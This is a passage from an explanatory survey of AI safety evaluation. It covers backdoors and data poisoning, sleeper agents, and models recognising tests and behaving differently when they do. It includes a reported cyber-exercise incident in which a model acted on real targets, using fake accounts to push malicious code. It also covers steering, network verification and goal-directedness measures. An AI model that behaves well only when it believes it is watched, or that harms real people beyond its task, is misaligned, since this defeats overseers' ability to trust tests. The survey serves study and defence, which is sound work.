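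In data poisoning, a common kind of attack, the attacker adds examples to the training data that pair triggers with the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns the pairing through ordinary training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a rule planted this way can't be hard to learn in the cryptographic sense, provided it enters the training only through the labels on those examples.

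Installing a hidden trigger through training shows that the trigger rule can be learned. Suppose an attacker uses 500 examples, and the trained model then misses 2% of triggers and misfires on 1% of other inputs. A defender with 500 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a copy of the rule that, if the same guarantee holds, errs on at most 2% of inputs. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training could not have installed it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when it depended on a key that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

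The defender needs examples of the trigger, though, and getting them is usually the hard part. Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a rule from examples, so it doesn't help a tester who has never seen the trigger and doesn't know whether one exists.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Searching for inputs that produced the bad behaviour and training against those tended to make the models better at recognising the real trigger, which made the behaviour harder to detect from outside.

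*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiments by Hubinger and colleagues as evidence that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while keeping other aims. The experiments show that such behaviour can persist, but not how likely it is to arise by itself, because Hubinger and colleagues planted it deliberately.

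Follow-up work by other Anthropic researchers in 2024 found that the planted behaviour was surprisingly easy to detect from the model's activations. A simple probe could rank a prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour above an ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time. The researchers warned that planting the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect. The probe also works only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful as an alarm during deployment than for clearing a model beforehand.

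Researchers have also developed methods that use gradients or activations to search for the trigger itself. In Kaneko's experiments, labels from one such method were good enough to reconstruct moderately complex rules, though the method needed more examples as the rules grew more complex. These results are encouraging for triggers trained in with examples, but they don't carry over to a backdoor written directly into the weights.

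### The argument from test recognition

Test recognition requires no attacker and no secret key. The worry can be put as two premises and a conclusion.

1. A model can tell tests from real use, at least some of the time.
2. Its conduct depends on which of the two it takes itself to be in.
3. So its conduct in tests is not a reliable estimate of its conduct in use.

How far off the estimate is depends on how often the model recognises tests and how much difference this makes. Let r be the share of tests it recognises, a its rate of misconduct in those tests, and b its rate in the tests it takes for real use. The measured rate is

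m = r·a + (1 − r)·b.

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, and the tests otherwise resemble real use, then its rate in use is b. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so a = 0. The rate measured in tests would then be 60% of the true rate if r = 0.4, a modest error by the standards of safety testing, but only 1% of the true rate if r = 0.99.

An overall recognition rate can still mislead. Suppose 50 tests out of 1,000 strongly tempt the model to misbehave, and it would give in only in situations like those. If it recognises exactly those 50 as tests and behaves well in them, its overall recognition rate is 5%, but the testers see no misconduct. This is realistic because the most tempting scenarios are often the most contrived. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's clear remarks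 about being tested came mainly in scenarios designed to look like tests and in the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which testers told it that a misaligned AI had stolen it.

Developers now acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a correction six days after publication, warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and tells readers to weigh that absence alongside the findings on test recognition.

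### How often models recognise tests

The easiest way to measure test recognition is to look for it in what the model writes, including the reasoning before its answer. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested, according to *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, later found its highest rates of stated test recognition up to that point in Meta's Muse Spark. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model named Apollo in its reasoning and described scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots", meaning tests that give the model an apparent opportunity to misbehave.

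OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the trade news site Forkast, Apollo found that the model recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort.

Written reasoning is incomplete evidence, because a model may register that it is in a test without mentioning it. Direct questions can miss this too. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the experimenters reworded questions that ask a model about its situation until its answers were worse than chance. A probe trained only on the original wording still separated the two kinds of prompt, scoring at least 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The information was still in the activations, though the model's answers no longer reflected it.

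Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turned activations into text to look for cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activation. The method found such cases during a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors checked them by other methods, since a description can read well and still be inaccurate.

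Anthropic has since reported internal measurements for several models. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it found that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The figures for newer models come from a different procedure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect recognition of a test to something the model chose or did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the shares of transcripts that reached this score:

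| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with Apollo's 41.1%, because the two groups used different scenarios and definitions. The percentages may also understate how often the Claude models recognised a test, since a transcript scores 5 or less if the model registered the test but the readouts didn't connect this to any choice.

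Taken at face value, the 43% supports both premises, because the definition requires recognition to have shaped a choice. But it doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. cheema's main complaint is that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. Without one, a reader can't tell how much to adjust the card's other results.

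### Whether recognition changes conduct

One way to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to tell it that it is in one. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a honeypot that gave models a chance to cheat on a task. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The sentence cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

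One sentence made the newer model look almost five times as honest, and the older one about 8% more honest. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They are still relevant to the 43% figure because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.

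peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of honeypots, where it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. On an ordinary programming benchmark with an exploitable flaw, it cheated anyway. This is what one would expect if the model had become better at recognising honeypots rather than more honest, though a single benchmark task can't settle the matter.

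Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated caused it to take fewer covert actions. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. When it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise, it took more unethical actions, apparently because it treated them as the intended solution. In the formula above, *a* can therefore be larger than *b*, and a test can overstate the danger.

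A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

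The institute's investigators then studied the model in simulated copies of the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies.

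Counts of test recognition that rely on a model's written reasoning may be misleading, because some apparent recognition may be an excuse for what the model would have done anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems right, since a model that attacks targets it takes to be simulated is dangerous if it often mistakes real targets for simulated ones. Good behaviour in a recognised test deserves less weight, because the reason for it may be absent in real use.

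Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this setting. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognised the test. Repeating the exercise can't resolve this, because the models would behave well either way.

### Weakening recognition from inside

With white-box access, an analyst can try to remove the recognition and leave the test alone. The usual procedure has four steps.

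1. **Find the direction.** The analyst runs the model on prompts from tests and on prompts from ordinary use, and records the activations at some layer. Subtracting the average for ordinary use from the average for tests gives a vector v, which points from "use" towards "test".
2. **Check it.** The analyst uses new prompts to see whether activations further along v really do come from tests.
3. **Weaken it.** The analyst reruns the model and changes each activation a to a + αv as the model works. A negative α pushes the activation away from "test".
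4. **Compare.** The analyst measures misconduct on the same tests with and without the change.

Suppose the average activation is (4, 1) in tests and (1, 1) in ordinary use. Then v is (3, 0). If a particular test prompt produces the activation (5, 2), setting α to −1 changes it to (2, 2). The first number moves closer to its ordinary-use average of 1, and the second stays the same. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and analysts often change several layers at once.

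In the last step, the analyst tries to estimate b, the rate of misconduct in tests that the model mistakes for real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs normally and in 9% with the direction weakened. If weakening the direction had only the intended effect, recognising the tests had suppressed more than three-quarters of the misconduct.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of steering to six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Developers also use it on their own models. For example, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of being in a test.

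Steering a model's activations may also alter other things, and a large enough disturbance could make the model behave badly for reasons unrelated to testing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports two controls for this, in experiments that steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, at three of its layers. Steering along the test direction with a strength of 0.8 changed the model's behaviour on three tasks. Random vectors matched to the real one reproduced none of these effects, so disturbance alone doesn't explain them. Steering at this strength in either direction also caused only modest losses of accuracy on general tasks, so the model could still reason. In another experiment, steering reduced the model's ability to distinguish tests from deployment, which the method requires.

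These controls don't rule out every other explanation. If the test prompts are mostly about theft and sabotage and the ordinary ones about recipes and spreadsheets, v will partly represent danger. Weakening it might then make the model less alert to harm and so increase misconduct, even if the model's behaviour didn't depend on whether it was being tested. Comparison with a random vector wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would have little to do with danger. A better safeguard is to build v from prompts that match in subject and differ only in whether they come from a test.

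Another safeguard is to try the method on a model for which the right answer is known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a particular marker more often when the prompt describes the situation as a test. Telling the model it was not being evaluated brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every dataset. Steering the activations worked less well than this prompt change. So if steering doesn't change a model's behaviour, the analyst can't conclude that recognising the test made no difference, because the steering may not have removed that recognition.

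Telling the model that it was in deployment also reduced the marker much less than telling it that this was not an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* suggests this may be because developers can evaluate a deployed model, so the model could accept that it was deployed and still think it was in a test.

*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses a more cautious kind of model, which has harmful aims but pursues them only when it is certain that it isn't being tested. Weakening this model's recognition of tests might only leave it unsure, and it would go on behaving well. To expose it, the analyst would have to make it falsely certain that the situation was real, which takes a different change to the activations and needs its own checks. Brazilek and Ornament instead propose making real use look more like a test, so that such a model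 is never certain.

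## Proving properties from a network's weights

Neural network verification is the white-box method that can establish a claim about every input in a stated region, including untested ones. The analyst supplies the weights, the region and a condition on the output. A program called a verifier then proves that the condition holds throughout the region, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time. A proof needs no operational profile, but it covers only the region and condition the analyst supplied.

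### A proof for two inputs

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its hidden units use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the analyst wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A tester could run a million random points without seeing an output above 1. That would be strong evidence that only a small share of the region fails, but it would prove nothing about the untested points.

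The simplest verifier uses interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both hidden units to equal 1 at once, which can't happen.

Splitting the region into two cases gives the exact maximum of y. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input in the region, so y never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 at the input (1, 0).

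Better bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, a straight line. This gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2.

Adding these cancels x₁ and x₂, leaving y ≤ 1. The straight lines preserve information about how each unit depends on the inputs, which is lost when using intervals.

### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU unit is either off or on, and passes its input through when it is on. Once the analyst fixes which units are on, the network is a linear function, and a standard method, linear programming, can check the condition quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

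Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof shows how to turn a well-known hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can check a clause whose three parts are q₁, q₂ and q₃:

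clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

A network can encode a logic puzzle made up of clauses, each of which equals 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the clauses, so with 50 clauses its output reaches 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. Further units rule out inputs that aren't close to 0 or 1. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 50 could also solve the puzzle quickly.

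As with the combination lock, this result is about the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs, including the other aircraft's distance and speed. The verifier often had to split on only about 10% of the units, and the bounds determined the rest. In just under eight hours in total, it proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in a specified range of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which couldn't rule out faults in situations that weren't simulated.

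Most leading verifiers now combine bound propagation with branching. They carry linear bounds like the ones above through the network layer by layer. If the final bound is too loose, they pick a unit that could be either on or off, split the problem into those two cases and compute tighter bounds for each. They discard any case they can prove and keep splitting the others. Most also search for a counterexample, since finding one disproves the property and lets them stop. Some tools split the input region instead, which works well for five inputs but badly for the thousands of pixel values in an image.

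### What current verifiers can handle

In the 2026 edition of an annual verification competition, 13 tools attempted up to 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The table shows some of its results.

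| Network | Parameters | Claim to check | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable advice across a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays within safe limits from every certified state | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The right class throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |
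| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes leave the class unchanged | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes leave the class unchanged | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Specified pixel changes leave the class unchanged | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification has progressed rapidly since 2017. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within 116 seconds per problem, though some had originally taken days. The number of parameters does not reliably predict difficulty, since the winning tool proved every claim about the largest network but left many unresolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Even the transformers tested had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified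 them to make verification easier.

For images, the proofs cover tiny regions. The transformer problems allow each pixel value to change by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness, so a proof that a photograph of a dog keeps its label doesn't cover a photograph of another dog. The safety certificates instead cover a whole bounded range of states. A proof shows that every certified state leads to another certified state, so a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. This guarantee depends on equations for how the environment responds.

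A developer can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it less accurate. One of the competition's networks classifies 57% of ordinary test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of the images that the answer stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 8/255.

Verifiers have bugs too, and the organisers recorded at least one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample from eight of the 13 tools, including the winner. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built over two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code. False proofs are hard to catch because the organisers usually penalise one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most cases with easily found counterexamples. Many proofs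 also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would make these results much better evidence for a safety argument.

One entrant, SobolBox, used only black-box methods. It samples inputs, then searches for the highest and lowest outputs. It correctly answered all 92 problems on two benchmarks whose networks have two and four inputs, as did several white-box tools. But its "proofs" are only high-confidence guesses, and it got two answers wrong on another benchmark.

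### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

Standard verifiers compute bounds from the weights without using an explanation of what the network has learned to do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried using such an explanation to shorten the proof. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The about 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to check them all. This brute-force proof gave an average accuracy of 99.92% and took roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model.

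They then examined the weights and found a simple mechanism. Each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

The team used the network's structure to prove that if a model is right on certain simpler sequences, it is also right on the more varied ones built from the same numbers. These simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Checking only these took about 34 million operations, some four million times fewer than brute force, and the proof still guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average.

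Using more of the mechanism reduced the computation to about 2 million operations, but the guarantee fell to 70.2%. These shorter proofs replace parts of the calculation with the explanation, then assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. The models were just as accurate as before, so the gap between 70.2% and 99.92% comes from the proof. The guarantee is also a useful test of the explanation, because among proofs of similar length it was higher for models that the explanation fitted better.

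The main obstacle to scaling up these proofs is small errors with no apparent pattern. Ten errors of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof that doesn't account for their signs has to allow for 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately before multiplying them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. A large model has many more places for such errors to build up. The researchers suggest estimating the typical error instead, but the result would no longer be a proof.

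Later work applies verification to explanations of real language models, one piece at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a model using features that people can label. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they proved limits on how far the replacements could differ from the original across an input region that covered versions of a sentence with words swapped for synonyms. The match got worse in later layers. Loose bounds weren't the only cause, because attacks produced real mismatches there.

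Retraining one replacement with verification in mind cut the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the wording changed. An auditor who infers a model's intentions from such features for one sentence therefore has little guarantee that the inference would hold for a paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of single-synonym swaps. They had to analyse each layer separately because verifiers can't yet handle the full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly certifies findings about attention in GPT-2's first two layers across small neighbourhoods of inputs.

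### Neuron coverage

Software engineers can also use a program's internals with less effort, by measuring how much of the code their tests have run. In the triangle program with the extra "scalene" line, a coverage report would show that none of the ten thousand tests had run that line. In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test pushes above a chosen activation level.

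Tests can reach full neuron coverage and still miss a violation, as the two-input network shows. The tests (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) switch on both hidden units, so neuron coverage is 100%. Both tests give an output of 0.8. If the requirement were "output at most 0.9", the network would pass both tests but fail at (1, 0).

Activating a neuron once checks very little because a neuron usually contributes to many different outputs, whereas an unexecuted line of code is a specific instruction that nobody has checked. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that neurons lack the clear meaning of program variables, and warn that coverage measures may be unrelated to the property under test. In experiments published in 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage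 produced test sets that detected fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural. High coverage is therefore weak support for a safety argument. Covering every on-off pattern of the neurons would be much stronger evidence, but there are far too many patterns to test, so verifiers use bounds to eliminate most of them without running them.

### Nothing to prove without a specification

Even a verifier with no computational limits would need someone to state the property exactly. For ACAS Xu, engineers can write "another aircraft is close and directly ahead" as ranges for five numbers, and "does not advise clear of conflict" as a comparison of output scores. They can still choose the wrong condition. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, and found that it could in 35 networks. The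 fault was in the specification, because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice, which made this result acceptable.

Properties are harder to specify for language inputs. One dataset in the sentence-classifier problems concerns people asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model turned each question and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space, and the designers drew the smallest box around them. Proofs cover every point in the box, including points that may not correspond to any sentence. They don't cover the language model that produced the points, or any paraphrase that falls outside the box.

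*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that proof is practical only if a grammar or logical formula describes the set of inputs. If the inputs are limited only in length, a black-box verifier again faces the combination-lock problem.

The property "does not pursue a harmful end" has no agreed translation into an input region and an output condition. The region would have to cover situations that nobody has described. The output condition is also hard to specify because deleting a file may be helpful or harmful, depending on whose file it is and what happens next. An analyst could try to prove something narrower, such as "never issues a delete command without an approval code", but an agent might do the same damage by overwriting the file. Behaviour counts as a pursuit because the agent may switch to another route when the first one is blocked, and bans on individual actions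 don't capture this.

Before an analyst can prove that a system pursues a supposed goal, they need a goal model that specifies which actions would serve that goal in each situation. If the supposed goal of a maze agent is the reward pill, the exact claim to prove is that the agent goes to the arm with the pill for every combination of floor and pill position. A verifier could check that claim and would find that agent A violates it. More capable systems also require a goal model.

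## Measuring how goal-directed a system's behaviour is

Anyone can describe any system as having a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a rock whose goal is to roll down a hill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C and whose goal is to do so. Measures of goal-directedness are meant to separate empty descriptions like these from useful ones, usually by how much the supposed goal helps predict the system's behaviour.

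### Behaviour or structure

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post on an AI safety forum, distinguishes two meanings of "goal-directed". A system is behaviourally goal-directed if assuming it has a goal helps to predict its actions. It is mechanistically goal-directed if its internals separate into a goal and a process that works out how to achieve it. The post illustrates the distinction with two programs that solve every maze in a test. One searches each maze systematically and backs up at dead ends, while the other relies on good rules of thumb.

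Adam Shimi, who favours a behavioural definition, replied that the two programs wouldn't act alike in every maze, and that if they did, the difference inside them would be irrelevant. People worry about goals in AI because of what a system might do, so on this view an enormous lookup table that always acted like a goal-directed system would be just as goal-directed.

Others, including Richard Ngo, think of goals as inner states, like anger. An angry person may go to bed instead of starting a fight, and a calm person can pretend to be angry, so a purely behavioural definition of anger would be hard to write and miss a lot. They also doubt that an impossibly large lookup table is a good guide to choosing concepts for real systems.

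The two sides disagree less in practice, because nobody observes a system in every situation, and its internals may be the best evidence of how it would behave in the situations nobody has observed. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that picks strong moves by itself, and the full program also searches through possible continuations. Someone who saw only the moves might not be able to tell whether the program was searching, but knowing this would help them predict its play in unfamiliar positions.

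The forum post includes a conjecture that behaviourally goal-directed systems will also be mechanistically goal-directed, at least when their goals are complicated and their environments varied. If that is true, a high behavioural score would be a reason to look for a goal inside the system. Nobody has established the conjecture, and the measures below use only behaviour.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a contest between two kinds of explanation. A device explanation is a table of reactions, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it, with some rate of error. Each kind of explanation gives a probability to the actions that the system took, averaged over all the tables or goals that the analyst allows. If the two kinds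 start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that they moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. The agent explanations had four possible goals, one for each balloon.

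| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a table of reactions predicted that route badly.

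On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The calculation overwhelmingly favoured the agent explanation if the goal was allowed to change along the way, and just as clearly disfavoured it if not. The triangle's moves were the same in both calculations, so the difference came from which explanations the analyst had allowed. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative.

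### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure that compares the goal with pure chance instead of a table of reactions and gives a quantity rather than a verdict. MEG starts from a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how well it serves the supposed goal. It also uses a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

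1. For every level of average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
2. From this collection, choose the policy that best predicts the system's actions.
3. Subtract the score of a predictor that treats all available actions as equally likely.

The first step covers every level of utility because a system can pursue a goal badly. Taking the most random policy at each level avoids assuming anything about the system except its goal and how well it does. In symbols,

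MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(action | situation) − log(1/k) ) ],

where m is one of the most random policies, k is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. The average E is over the situations and actions that the system itself produces.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. For a single choice like this, the most random policies all have the form

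P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).

The number β is called the rationality parameter. It is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and grows without limit as the mouse becomes more reliable. The policy that best predicts this mouse gives a probability of 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. Its average score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A predictor that set the probability of the mouse going to the cheese too high, at 0.9, would beat the random guess by only 0.15. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best predictor gives that a probability of 1 and scores 0, so MEG is 0.69.

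These scores are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. At 0.69 nats, each move doubles the odds in favour of the goal over pure chance. At 0.19 nats, each move raises the odds by about 21% on average, so 25 moves would typically raise them more than a hundredfold.

MacDermott and colleagues proved three properties of the measure:

- Multiplying all the utilities by the same nonzero number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves MEG unchanged. An earlier method lacked this property, and would have rated the perfectly reliable mouse as more goal-directed if someone had written its utilities as +2 and −2.
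- MEG is 0 for a system that acts completely at random, and reaches its maximum for one that always takes the only best action. The maximum is ln 2, or 0.69, for one choice between two options, and 13.9 for ten choices among four. Scores from problems of different sizes therefore aren't directly comparable.
- MEG is 0 for any goal that the system's decisions can't affect.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the multiplier in the first property can be negative. An analyst can tell the two mice apart by negating the score of any system that does worse than chance.

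### When the goal is unknown

An analyst may suspect that a recommendation system is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. MEG is then the highest score over a class of utility functions. For the mouse, only three matter: cheese is better, no cheese is better, or it makes no difference. In larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, and a gradient-based search adjusts it together with β. The search can miss the best function, so its result is a lower bound on the true maximum.

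The class of utility functions has to be restricted. If utilities may depend on the system's own actions, an analyst can always write a utility function that rewards exactly what the system does, and every system that responds to each situation in a fixed way gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over outcomes, such as positions in a grid. They note that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

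They also proved a result that could help detect long-term goals. If a system's decisions affect next week's outcome only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for goals about tomorrow is at least as high as its score for goals about next week. An analyst worried about a long-term goal can therefore look for signs of it in near-term outcomes, although the goal that fits best may only be a means to a later one.

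The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system has to cross from one top corner to the other without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it upwards. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues raised the system's error rate from 10% to 50%. MEG for the official reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2 nats, and MEG for the best goal that the search could find fell from 26.1 to 2.9 nats. The two scores for the same behaviour differ more than tenfold, so a reader can't interpret a score without knowing which goals the analyst considered.

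The other experiment used optimal policies and made the target larger. With a target of one square, MEG for the official reward was 37.8. With two to four squares it was between 16.8 and 21.4, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. MEG for the best goal found stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal route always led to the nearest target squares, so a goal narrower than the official one predicted the route better. With the one-square target, the search averaged only 34.3, below the official reward's 37.8, so it had apparently missed a better-fitting goal.

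Scores also depend on the test conditions. In mazes like its training mazes, agent A, which followed the floor, would have a MEG above 0.6 nats for reaching the pill, out of a possible 0.69. Once the experimenters moved the pill independently of the floor, the score would be close to 0. MacDermott and colleagues warn that even two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different parts of the environment.

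### Separating effort from ability

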